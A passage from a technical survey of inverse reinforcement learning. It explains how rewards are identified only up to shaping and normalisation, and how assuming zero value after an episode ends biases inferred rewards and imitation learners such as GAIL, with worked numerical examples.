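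Even when the theorem applies, the estimate may be very sensitive to errors. Suppose the true reward is w = −1.587 and g = 0, and the observer misjudges the second door probability by one percentage point. With a closing risk of 4 in 9, the error in g is about 0.15. With a risk of 1 in 90, the effective discount factor is 0.89, so the lines are almost parallel and the error in g is about 5. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity in general terms.

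The choice of the second environment therefore matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which deliberately chosen environments led to more transferable rewards than randomly chosen ones. The paper presents algorithms that choose which environment to observe, with guarantees on how much data they need. The method assumes that the experimenter can change how the environment works without changing the demonstrator's reward.

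#### Deadlines and direct questions

A known deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment, because fewer steps remain near the end. Suppose the room closes after the second step and nothing of value follows. On the last step, the agent with g = 0 leaves with probability 0.83. The agent with g = 20 practically always leaves, because otherwise it loses the prize. An observer who records choices separately for each step could therefore work out both w and g.

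According to Cao and colleagues, Kuno Kim and others published a result of this type in 2021 for deterministic environments with zero value after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extend it to random transitions and any known final reward. The result holds only if the agent knows about the deadline, the observer knows the value of what comes afterwards, and the reward is the same at every step. If the reward may change over time, the ambiguity returns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping, with a separate potential for each step, and up to changes that affect only events of probability zero.

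The observer could also ask the person to compare short pieces of experience. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons like these, including comparisons with nothing, would determine the reward for every possible transition. If the answers follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person with w = −1.587 prefers one step in the room to nothing 17 per cent of the time, and a person with w = 0.413 prefers it 60 per cent of the time. This method requires that people's answers be consistent with their choices and that they can judge one step in isolation.

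### Setting the payoff from exit to zero

Economists have dealt with the same ambiguity for longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent for linear rewards, so both fields face the problem. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analysed it in 2002 and, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), also showed that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs unless the economist restricts people's preferences.

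Suppose a firm decides each year whether to be in a market. Besides its observed revenue, its payoffs depend on the cost of entering, the yearly fixed cost of operating and the value it recovers when it exits, for example by selling its equipment. With γ = 0.9, suppose the exit value rises by 20, the fixed cost falls by 2 and the entry cost rises by 18. This change is potential shaping with Φ = −20 when the firm is in the market and 0 when it is outside, so the firm enters and exits as often as before.

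Data on entry and exit therefore cannot determine all three payoffs. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applied studies set one of them to zero, which is called a normalisation. A common choice is the exit value. One payoff has to be fixed before the others can be estimated, so an economist who sets the exit value to zero need not believe the equipment is worthless.

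*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) puts the usual normalisations into one formula. The analyst picks fixed weights over actions and requires the weighted average of the rewards in each state to equal a known number. Putting all the weight on one action fixes that action's reward. Equal weights and an average of zero make the rewards in each state add up to zero. In the room, setting the reward for leaving to zero gives w = −1.587, and setting the reward for staying to zero gives g = 15.87. Making the two rewards add up to zero gives w = −1.443 and g = 1.443.

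### Which predictions survive a wrong choice

A normalisation is harmless if it does not affect the answer the analyst wants. The table shows what four rewards from the line predict after three changes to the room. All four predict a door probability of 0.80 before any change.

| Assumption | w | g | Door probability if each stay earns 1 more | If the reward for leaving doubles | If the room may close (4 in 9) |
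|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is worth 0 | −1.587 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The two rewards add up to 0 | −1.443 | 1.443 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 15.87 | 0.48 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
| Leaving is worth 20 | 0.413 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |

A payment of a known size has the same effect in every row. If two rewards differ by potential shaping, adding the payment to both leaves that difference unchanged, so both still predict the same behavior. The analyst can therefore predict the effect of paying people to stay without knowing whether they like the room.

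Doubling the reward for leaving is different because the size of the change depends on g, which the analyst has only assumed. Doubling both rewards would avoid this problem, since twice a shaping term is still a shaping term. The risk of closure is a problem for another reason. It changes the transition probabilities, so the terms that used to cancel no longer do. For the same reason, observing the agent in a room that may close helps to determine the reward. When the effect of a change depends on the normalisation, observing how people respond to the change can reveal something about the missing payoff.

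According to the survey of dynamic games, Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki studied in 2014 how normalisations affect predictions about policy changes. In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues extended the analysis to nearly every kind of prediction that applied researchers make about a single decision-maker. For example, the normalisation would not affect a firm's predicted response to a fixed entry subsidy, but it could affect the predicted response to a percentage tax on an unobserved exit value.

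The same three economists showed in 2017 that predictions about fixed changes in payoffs, such as a fixed subsidy, can fail when firms compete, even though they are safe for a single decision-maker. According to the survey, each firm's best decision depends on what its rivals are likely to do, much as it depends on the transition probabilities. A subsidy changes the rivals' behaviour, and so changes the environment in which each firm chooses.

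*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) objects to reporting predictions of the unsafe kind as if the data had determined them. For example, the door probability of 0.80 after a doubling of g follows from the assumption that g is zero, since twice zero is still zero. The paper proves that a prediction can be identified only if it is the same for all equivalent rewards. I think reporting the range of predictions along the line would be more honest, although a range from 0.80 to 0.97 may be of limited use to someone who has to make a decision.

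### An action of known payoff

Sometimes the analyst actually knows one payoff. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) assumes that every state has an anchor action whose reward is known. It uses those rewards to recover the whole reward function without estimating the transition probabilities.

Their method learns the action values Q directly, for instance with a neural network, by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, which determines the differences between action values within each state. The second applies only to steps at which the agent took the anchor action. It is the squared gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and it determines the level of the action values:

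Q(s, anchor) = known reward + γ × (average soft value of the next state)

Once Q is known everywhere the agent goes, the same equation gives the rewards for all the other actions. In the room, the anchor is leaving, which has a known reward of 0. The calculation is then the same as the earlier one, which worked backwards from the door probability, and it again gives w = −1.587.

Random transitions make the squared gap hard to estimate. The record contains one next state for each step, not the average over all possible next states, so squaring the gap for that one state adds the variance of its value to the error. An algorithm could then reduce the error by making the values of the next states too similar. Kang and colleagues correct for this with an inner maximisation that estimates the squared gap without the extra variance. They prove that the method converges to the right action values,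 with a statistical error proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations. In simulations of Rust's bus engine problem, including a version with a very large number of states, it matched or outperformed the alternatives.

These results depend on the anchor being assigned the correct value. Kang and colleagues note that this value does not affect the fitted policy, so a wrong value does not worsen the fit. If the true reward for leaving is 20 and the analyst enters 0, the estimated reward for staying converges to −1.587 instead of +0.413 as the data grow.

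However, they go too far when they claim that methods that identify the reward only up to shaping cannot support counterfactual analysis, meaning prediction under changed conditions. The effect of a fixed payment for staying is one such prediction, and it is the same for every reward on the line. Predictions about a new closing risk or a different discount factor do need an anchor, and the analyst then needs evidence for its value other than the recorded choices.

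## How terminal states distort the inferred reward

IRL programs often assume that everything after the end of an episode has zero value, and the user may never notice this assumption. It can change the size of the inferred rewards and even reverse their signs. Economists make a similar assumption when they set the payoff from exit to zero, but they usually know they are making it.

### From a missing choice to a wrong reward

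The likelihood is a product over recorded choices. An agent in a terminal state makes no choice, so that state contributes no factor of its own. The episode ends there, so the record includes no later behavior that could show how good or bad the state is for the agent.

What follows the end still affects the record, but only through the earlier choices that can lead there. In the room with the door, the value of leaving is g plus the discounted value of whatever lies outside, so the person leaves more often if the outside is pleasant.

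Gleave and Toyer recommend treating a finite demonstration as infinite by padding it with a virtual absorbing state whose reward the algorithm has to learn. They report that implementations often model episodes as having a finite but variable length instead, which implicitly sets the absorbing state's reward to zero. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation learning, likewise reports that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero.

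The algorithm then looks for the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's choices, while counting whatever comes after leaving as zero. Suppose what comes after actually adds 18 to the value of leaving. The algorithm would then undervalue leaving by 18, and to reproduce the demonstrator's choices it has to make leaving more rewarding or staying less rewarding. The error therefore ends up in whichever rewards the algorithm is free to change.

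If no reward can compensate for the error, the fit is poor, which warns the user. For example, suppose a room has two doors, one to a garden and one to a corridor, and each step in the garden is worth 0.2 more than a step in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, this adds 1.8 to the value of choosing the garden door, so a Boltzmann agent chooses it about six times as often. A program that sets the value of both endings to zero and has no separate reward for each door predicts that the agent uses the doors equally often. If the program has a separate reward for each door, it fits the choices perfectly by making the garden door worth 1.8 more, so the user can't tell from the fit that the garden's value has been assigned to the door.

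### Where the zero enters the algorithms

The trajectory model of Ziebart and colleagues needs a sum of exp(R) over all the paths that start in each state. Their algorithm computes these sums in a backward pass, which starts from the terminal states with Z = 1 and repeatedly applies

Z(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s)) Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), with the sum running over the actions a

The probability of an action is Z(s, a)/Z(s). The logarithm of Z is the soft value without discounting, so starting from Z = 1 gives the end a value of zero. Slides by Maximilian Luz (2019), which accompany a public implementation, also start from Z = 1 at every terminal state.

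If the two actions in the room with the door have separate rewards and there is no discounting, the sum for leaving is exp(g) and the sum for staying is exp(w) × Z. Z is the total of these two sums, so Z = exp(g)/(1 − exp(w)), and the probability of leaving is 1 − exp(w). Eight exits in ten choices therefore imply that w = log 0.2 ≈ −1.61, whatever the value of g, because every path collects g exactly once.

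The estimate of w is the logarithm of the share of stays, so it is negative for anyone who ever leaves. For someone at a concert who decides to stay 99 times out of 100, the estimate is log 0.99 ≈ −0.01, which would mean that they slightly dislike the music. If the person's evening is long but fixed and each step outside is worth u, an extra step at the concert means one fewer step outside. The calculation then estimates w − u, although the program labels the result as the reward for staying.

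Ziebart and colleagues' study of taxi drivers makes the same assumption by representing the destination as an absorbing state with no additional costs. But a driver who can pick up another passenger after arriving has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to the road. The learned road costs would include the income lost by arriving later. They could still predict routes well, but would poorly predict what the same driver would do with no further passengers to pick up.

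If there are several ways to stay, the rewards may have to be even lower. Suppose the room has two chairs, and sitting in either for one step earns w. Each extra step doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by exp(w). If w = −0.5, the total weight grows by a factor of 2 × 0.61 = 1.21 per step, so the sum is infinite. It is finite only if w is below −log 2, or about −0.69. Ziebart and colleagues mention this problem for absorbing states with zero reward, and add that the best-fitting weights must give a finite sum if every demonstration ends in a finite number of steps. In this example, the fitted reward for sitting must therefore be below −0.69, even if the demonstrator likes sitting.

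In Vroman's pseudocode for the 2011 algorithm, by contrast, the value of every state starts at its own reward, and every sweep of value iteration updates terminal states like all the others. The goal in her puddle grid is absorbing, so if the transition table represents it as a state that leads to itself, the algorithm adds its reward again in every sweep. With γ = 0.9, the goal's value is 1.9 times its reward after one sweep, about 6.9 times after ten, and 10 times in the limit. The goal's weight then also acts as the reward after the end, so the algorithm learns that reward instead of setting it to zero.

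A programmer could also represent the goal as a state with no outgoing transitions. The sum over next states is then empty, so the goal's value is just its reward. The pseudocode is the same in both cases, but here the goal's empty row in the transition table again makes its future value zero.

### Counting the goal once, for ever or never

When rewards are assigned to states, the programmer has to decide how often an agent that reaches the goal receives the goal's reward, and three conventions are in use.

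Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the terminal state's reward once, when the agent reaches that state and the episode ends. To make all demonstrations equally long, they add an auxiliary absorbing state after the end, as Gleave and Toyer suggest, but fix its reward at zero. They designed this padding to speed up the calculation without changing the learned reward, so it makes explicit the usual assumption that the agent receives no reward after the episode ends.

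The 2011 algorithm, with a goal that leads to itself, counts the reward for ever.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) uses the example of ships sailing to a port. The data consist of state-action pairs, and rewards are assigned to those pairs. Because a ship stops acting when it reaches the port, the move into the port can have a reward, but the program never counts being in the port.

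To compare the three conventions, suppose the person in the room receives a reward w at every step there, including the step on which they leave, and the place behind the door has a state reward x. The other assumptions are unchanged, including soft values, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a door probability of 0.8. If A is the total value of reaching the goal, the person's choices imply that w − 0.1A = −1.763.

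| Convention | Value of reaching the goal | What the choices determine | Goal reward x if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted once | x | w − 0.1x = −1.763 | 17.63 |
| Counted for ever | 10x | w − x = −1.763 | 1.763 |
| Never counted | 0 | w = −1.763 | no value fits |

The goal reward inferred from the same behaviour is thus 1/(1 − γ) = 10 times larger if the program counts the reward once than if it counts it forever. With γ = 0.99, the ratio is 100, and the two estimates are about 162 and 1.62.

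This matters when someone learns a reward with one program and uses it in another. Suppose the first program counts the goal reward for ever and learns x = 1.763 with w = 0. If the second program counts that reward only once, the predicted door probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.26. If instead the first program counts the goal reward once and learns a value of 17.63, that reward is worth 176 in a second program that counts it for ever, and the predicted person practically always leaves immediately.

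If the program never counts the goal, changing x does not change any action value, so the gradient for x is zero and x keeps its random starting value. Only a negative reward for ordinary steps can then explain why the person leaves so quickly, and w must be −1.763 even if the person is indifferent to the room and loves what is outside.

Rewarding the move into the goal does not always solve this. Heim's example gives a large positive reward for entering the port and a small negative reward for every other move, with no discounting. If every ship eventually arrives, both in the record and in the model, the recorded and predicted voyages each contain exactly one move into the port. The gradient with respect to the port reward is then zero, whatever the size of that reward. We can infer from the data how large the penalty for other moves is, but not whether the captains care greatly about the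 port.

A program can also mix two conventions by mistake, including the goal's features in the feature totals but leaving the goal's reward out of the backward pass. If the demonstrators choose one of two goals in 80 per cent of episodes and the model predicts that choice in 50 per cent, each gradient step raises that goal's weight without changing the predicted choices. Unless other features close the gap, the weight keeps growing at a constant rate until the user stops the program.

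### A garden behind the door

The original version of the room with the door has separate rewards for staying and leaving, w and g. Now suppose the door opens onto a garden, where the person receives u at every step for ever and has no further choices to make. The garden is worth u/(1 − γ) = 10u on arrival. This is the formula that *LS-IQ* (2023), a paper on an IRL method that learns action values, gives for an absorbing state. The value of leaving includes the discounted amount, as it does in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), so

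Q(leave) = g + 9u

Working backwards from the door probability of 0.8, as before, now gives

w − 0.1g − 0.9u = −1.587

This one equation is all that the choices determine.

Suppose the true values are u = 2, g = 0 and w = 0.213. The person likes the room a little and the garden much more. An analyst who sets both u and g to zero infers w = −1.587 and concludes that the person dislikes the room. The likelihood is as high as it can be, and a larger record would give the same answer more precisely.

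The analyst's reward is still useful while the garden is there, since it predicts the right door probability. But suppose a builder replaces the garden with an empty corridor, which is worth 0 per step. The analyst's reward again predicts that the person leaves with a probability of 0.80 at each choice. With the true reward, the soft value of the room solves

V = log(exp(0.213 + 0.9V) + 1)

which gives V ≈ 2.77 and a door probability of exp(−2.77), or about 0.06. The analyst expects the person to stay for a quarter of a step on average before leaving, while the real person stays for about 15 steps.

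The table shows how the prediction depends on what the garden is really worth. All four rows have g = 0 and a door probability of 0.80 while the door leads to the garden.

| Garden, per step (u) | Room, per step (w) | Door probability after the corridor replaces the garden |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.487 | 0.92 |
| 0 | −1.587 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.687 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.06 |

The direction of the error depends on the task. Gleave and Toyer expect the absorbing state's reward to be high in tasks where the agent should finish quickly and low in tasks where it has to stay alive. If u is positive and the program uses zero, the estimate of w is too low by 0.9u, so ordinary steps appear less rewarding than they are. If the episode ends when a robot falls over, u is negative and the estimate is too high. The robot then appears to be rewarded for every step, when it may only be avoiding the fall.

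The size of the error also depends on which reward the analyst estimates. If the analyst knows that w = 0.213 and estimates g instead, with u still set to zero, the equation gives g = 18, when the true reward for going through the door is 0. An error of 2 in the after-end reward therefore causes an error of 1.8 in w or 18 in g, depending on which is estimated, because the person stays in the garden for ever but goes through the door only once.

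Treating u as one more unknown lets the gradient pass through the choices that lead to the garden, but it does not determine the rewards uniquely. The likelihood depends on the three rewards only through w − 0.1g − 0.9u, so gradient ascent always moves them in the same proportions. Starting from zero, it stops at w = −0.87, g = 0.09 and u = 0.78, which explains the choices about equally by a bad room and a good garden. A different starting point would give different rewards with the same likelihood.

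### Constant shifts in longer and shorter episodes

When episodes can end, adding a constant c to every reward is harmless only if the reward after the end also rises by c, as the previous section showed. Otherwise the return of a T-step episode changes by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), or cT without discounting, so a positive c favors longer episodes and a negative c favors shorter ones.

*DERAIL* contains a pair of tasks that isolate this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a time limit, or go to a terminal state and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that never ends the episode collects 10 in the positive task and −10 in the negative one, while an agent that ends it after one step collects 1 or −1. The rewards differ only by a constant of 2, but that reverses which behaviour is best. If the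 terminal state also gave +1 or −1 for each remaining step, both behaviours would earn the same total within each task.

Snoswell and colleagues state that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the optimal policy. That is correct for endless tasks, but their model allows demonstrations of different lengths. Their worked example is a chain of four states with paths of one to four states. Without discounting, the four paths are equally likely if every reward is zero, but the longest path has a probability of 64 per cent if every state has a reward of 1, and 3 per cent if every state has a reward of −1.

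In a program that fixes the after-end reward at zero, the constant therefore controls how long the modelled agent wants the episode to last, and the algorithm will set it to match the lengths of the recorded episodes. In a grid world with weights for ground, puddle and goal, if the program counts the goal for ever, adding 5 to all three weights leaves every choice probability the same, so it is meaningless to ask whether the agent likes ordinary ground. If the program counts the goal once or never, the weight for ground has a definite sign, but that sign depends on the assumption that what follows is worth zero.

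Potential shaping needs similar care. Over an episode of T steps that begins in s₀ and ends in s_T, shaping with the potential Φ changes the return by

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can influence the first term by choosing where and when to end the episode, so the terminal state needs a potential of zero. Without discounting, any potential works if it is the same in every terminal state and the agent is certain to reach one, because every episode then gains the same amount.

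For example, suppose w starts at −1.587, g and u start at zero, and the potential is 10 behind the door and 0 in the room. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for leaving. It should also subtract 1 from the reward for every later step, but a program that stops at the door never does this. The door probability therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.92, whereas it would have stayed at 0.80 if the program had included the later subtractions.

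The same calculation explains how the reward inferred by the analyst of the garden could fit the data perfectly and still be so wrong. Suppose the garden has a potential of 20 and the room has a potential of 18. Shaping then lowers the reward in the garden by 2, lowers the reward for staying in the room by 1.8, and changes the reward for going through the door by 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0. The result is the reward that the analyst inferred. It is equivalent to the true reward as long as the door leads to the garden. If the door leads to the corridor instead, the terms no longer cancel, because the corridor does not have a potential of 20.

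### Conditions that hold in every final state

The garden stands for everything that is true after the end, and some of those things may matter far more than others. Stuart Armstrong's post *Goal completion* describes an AI system that has to fly a passenger along a line to a space station. On each turn it can change the rocket's velocity by up to 3 units in either direction, and the trip ends when the rocket is at the station with zero velocity. The specified part of its reward is −1 for each turn before then, and it has to infer the rest from the flights of human pilots.

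Accelerating by 3 kills the passenger, which carries a penalty of 1,000, and accelerating by 2 makes the passenger uncomfortable, which carries a penalty of 10. Flying past the station shakes a pair of dice off the windscreen, which carries no penalty. The pilots speed up by 1 per turn for the first half of the trip and slow down by 1 per turn for the second half, so every recorded flight ends with the passenger alive and the dice still attached. Armstrong asks whether the system could tell that the first condition is hugely important and the second irrelevant.

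Suppose that after docking, each step with a living passenger is worth c and each step with the dice attached is worth d. Every recorded flight ends with c + d per step, so neither number affects how the recorded endings compare with each other. The total can affect how much the pilots hurry, as the value of the garden did, but it does not reveal how much comes from the passenger and how much from the dice.

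Any further evidence must come from actions the pilots avoided. Accelerating harder would have shortened the trip, so a system that knows how the rocket works can infer that harder acceleration is bad in some way. Overshooting the station would have wasted time anyway, so the fact that pilots never do it is no evidence about the dice. The evidence about the passenger is also incomplete, because if no pilot ever accelerates by 3, a penalty of 100 explains this almost as well as a penalty of 1,000. The follow-up post, *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*, notes that the pilots never accelerate by 2 or 3, so their flights cannot show how much worse one is than the other.

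Setting the after-end value to zero creates another danger. Suppose the algorithm represents the harm of a death as a penalty for every turn with a dead passenger on board. If the penalties stop at docking, a death twelve turns before the end incurs twelve penalties, while a death one turn before the end incurs only one. A system trained on this reward might brake gently for most of the trip and then fatally hard at the end if that saved enough time. If the penalties continued forever after docking, the total penalty would be about the same whenever the death happened.

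The follow-up post also shows that the zero after docking has to be built into the reward. In this version, the trip takes 13 turns. A feature present on every turn has a weight proportional to −1, and another, present only when the rocket is docked, has a weight of +1. The two cancel after docking, so the reward is zero from then on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted per-turn penalties total 10 over all time and the docking bonus totals 2.54, leaving a net penalty of 7.46 for the whole trip.

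Without the docking bonus, the rocket would go on losing 1 per turn at the station. Every plan that avoids hard acceleration would then score −10, whether or not the rocket ever docked, so the system would gain nothing by going to the station. Armstrong also considers the reverse signs, +1 per turn and −1 for being docked, in which case the best plan is to do anything except dock. The penalty for a turn in flight therefore encourages haste only relative to the reward for a turn at the station.

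One of Armstrong's suggestions is to add recordings of unusual but valid decisions, such as a pilot rushing to deliver urgently needed medical supplies. This pilot might accept some discomfort but still refuse to kill a passenger, which would help separate the two penalties. Recordings with different endings could also help separate the values of conditions that always occur together in the original flights.

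### Is zero only a choice of units?

One could object that reward has no natural zero. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and the choice of scale doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, assigning zero reward to the time after an episode ends may only set the point from which all other rewards are measured.

This is right if every other reward moves by the same amount. In the garden example, the true rewards per step are 0.213 for the room, 2 for the garden and 0 for the corridor, and going through the door earns 0. Taking the garden as the zero point means subtracting 2 from each reward, so the room becomes −1.787, the door −2, the garden 0 and the corridor −2. The door probabilities are then 0.80 with the garden and 0.06 with the corridor, the same as with the original rewards.

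The analyst's mistake was to give the corridor a reward of zero as well. Once the garden's reward has been set to zero as a choice of units, giving the corridor the same reward assumes that the person values the two equally. Assuming that g is zero does no harm in this case, since with w = −1.587, g = 0 and a corridor worth −2, the predicted door probability is again 0.06. The analyst needs to know how much worse the corridor is than the garden, and choices made while the door led only to the garden contain no information about this.

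The objection therefore holds if there is a single ending that stays the same wherever someone uses the reward, or if all the endings are equally good. It fails for a robot that can either finish its task or fall over, because a program that gives both endings a value of zero treats them as equally good, which is more than a choice of unit. A separate reward for the final step can account for the difference between them in the original environment, but may not if the consequences of finishing or falling change.

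The algorithm must also be free to move all the other rewards. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) questions the usual view that a value of zero after termination means "no information". Zero makes every ending look bad if all rewards are positive, and good if they are all negative. According to the paper, a designer can control this effect by adding an offset that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, an offset that changes how attractive the ending is can also change the optimal policy.

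In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer can see the signs of the rewards, but an IRL program may restrict them before training begins. Gleave and Toyer warn that some neural network architectures force the learned reward to be always positive, or always negative, until the episode ends. Suppose such a network gives staying and leaving the same reward, and the reward after the end is zero. With soft values, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, any positive reward gives a probability of leaving below 0.165, and any negative reward gives one above it. A network that can produce only positive rewards therefore cannot fit the person who leaves in eight of ten choices.

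## Experiments on survival and termination bias, and the corrections

When a program counts all reward after an episode ends as zero, the reward it learns can push an agent to prolong episodes (survival bias) or end them early (termination bias), whatever the demonstrator wanted. Most measurements of these biases come from adversarial imitation, a relative of IRL in which a classifier supplies the reward.

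### A classifier that supplies the reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known method of this kind, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. It trains a classifier and a learner in turn. The classifier receives state-action pairs from the expert and from the learner, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the expert. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the learner's policy to collect a reward that rises with D. If the classifier sees equally many pairs from both, its best possible output is

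D(s, a) = expert's share / (expert's share + learner's share)

where each share is the fraction of all steps in which the expert, or the learner, takes action a in state s. Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

- −log(1 − D), which is never negative;
- log D, which is never positive;
- log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign.

The bias has the same cause in likelihood methods as in GAIL. MLIRL can usually give a step either a positive or a negative reward, so the error ends up in the fitted reward, as it did for the garden behind the door. GAIL's reward formula may fix the sign in advance, so the error appears in the agent's behaviour, as lingering or giving up. The scores below therefore show how strongly the sign of a reward affects behaviour, not how wrong a reward fitted by maximum likelihood would be. They apply most directly to IRL programs whose reward network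 can produce only one sign.

The classifier's reward also ends up less informative than a reward from MLIRL. Once the learner copies the expert perfectly, the optimal D is 0.5 for every step the expert takes, so all those steps have the same reward.

### A detour that earns more than the expert's path

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while a learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal.

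Suppose the reward is −log(1 − D). The expert never goes back, so D is 0 for that step and so is the reward. The two returns are

expert's path: r(1→2) + γ r(2→goal)

detour: r(1→2) + γ² r(1→2) + γ³ r(2→goal)

The detour delays the goal by two steps but collects r(1→2) a second time. The expert's path is better only if

r(1→2) < r(2→goal) × (1 − γ²)/γ

With γ = 0.99, r(1→2) would have to be less than about 0.02 times r(2→goal).

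The classifier's rewards for 1→2 and 2→goal have a ratio of 0.63, far from this one. Half of the expert's steps are 1→2 and half are 2→goal. Of the learner's four steps, two are 1→2 and one is 2→goal. The best D is therefore 0.5 for 1→2 and 2/3 for 2→goal. The corresponding rewards are about 0.3 and 0.477 with the paper's base-10 logarithms, or 0.69 and 1.10 with natural logarithms, and their ratio is the same in any base. With natural logarithms, the return is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's path.

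More training does not remove the problem. Suppose the learner already copies the expert exactly and the step back still earns nothing. Then D is 0.5 for both of the expert's steps, so the two rewards are equal, and the detour is better whenever γ is above about 0.618. The next round of reinforcement learning would therefore lead the learner away from the correct policy. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives the same threshold for an agent that follows the expert until just before the goal and then alternates forever between an expert action and another action. Most experiments use a discount factor far above this threshold.

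The reward log D is negative at every step, so an agent can limit its losses by ending the episode early. This suits a task that the agent should finish quickly, provided that finishing the task is the only way to end the episode. The reward is unsuitable for a walking robot because the robot can also end the episode by falling over.

### Good scores without demonstrations

If the sign alone affects behaviour this much, an agent might do well without learning anything from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on the Hopper robot by replacing the trained classifier with one that always outputs 0.5. With the positive formula, the agent then receives the same reward, 0.69, at every step. It scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which had learned from the expert's actions. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so an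 agent given any constant positive reward learns to stay upright.

Jena and colleagues ran the opposite control with a constant reward of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 per step. In a small grid room where only the goal ends the episode, the agent reached the goal in every test. When it also had to pick up a key and unlock a door, it still succeeded a quarter of the time. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from the demonstrations, unless the experimenter also reports such a control.

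The wrong sign can also make an agent fail despite a large amount of expert data. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual reality headsets control a simulated robot arm, either to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible or to push one block next to another. An agent with the positive formula and no special treatment of endings failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learned quickly from the same kind of data. DAC learns a reward for the absorbing state, but its pseudocode also uses the formula that can take either sign, so the comparison may combine the effects of two changes.

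### One algorithm with opposite biases

*DERAIL* provides a cleaner test with two tasks whose rewards differ only in sign. The agent should prolong the episode in EarlyTerm+, where the reward is positive, and end it early in EarlyTerm−, where it is negative. An algorithm that favours long episodes regardless of the demonstrations will do well on EarlyTerm+ and badly on EarlyTerm−.

*DERAIL* ran three public implementations of GAIL, along with a method that learns from preference comparisons, 15 times each.

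| Program | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL from the imitation library | as good as the expert | worse than random |
| GAIL from Stable Baselines | as good as the expert | worse than random |
| GAIL from Justin Fu's code | worse than random | as good as the expert |
| Preference comparisons | from random to expert level | from random to expert level |

Tests on EarlyTerm+ alone would suggest that Fu's version was broken and the other two were excellent, while tests on EarlyTerm− alone would suggest the reverse. The preference method's results depended on luck, because the program compares segments of equal length and ignores whether a segment ends the episode. All segments then look equally good, and the reward keeps its random starting values.

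*DERAIL* attributes this bias to the zero value of terminal states, but zero is correct in these two tasks because the agent earns nothing after the end. The GAIL programs fail because they combine that zero with a reward that tends to have one sign. A likelihood method whose reward can take either sign should pass both tests, since demonstrations that never end early would raise the fitted reward for ordinary steps and demonstrations that end at once would lower it. *DERAIL* does not test this, since it ran its two maximum entropy IRL programs only on tasks of fixed length. Passing both tests would also not show that a program could handle an ending that has value for the demonstrator.

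### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

DAC's correction is to apply the classifier to the absorbing state as well. It adds a number to each state's description, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else, and sets all the other numbers to zero in the absorbing state. Every expert or learner episode that reaches a terminal state then gets an extra step from the absorbing state to itself. The classifier estimates D for this step like any other, and the agent receives the resulting reward at every step after the episode ends, forever.

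Suppose again that the learner in the three-state example copies the expert. D is 0.5 for the absorbing state too, so the reward is 0.69 at every step, before and after the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a discounted return of 69.3. The detour's return is about 68.6, because one of its steps has zero reward and delaying the end no longer adds anything. If the expert is a robot that never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's record. D is close to 0 there, so after a fall the learner receives the lowest possible reward at every step, forever.

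This resembles treating the after-end reward u as an unknown in MLIRL, and it has the same limitation. The learned number helps the agent end episodes when the expert does, but it does not measure how much the expert values what follows, because the classifier compares only how often the agent and the expert reach the absorbing state.

#### The closed form

A program could also calculate the total reward after the end directly, as in the garden example. It would add γ r(end)/(1 − γ) to the reward for the final step, where r(end) is the learned reward per step in the absorbing state.

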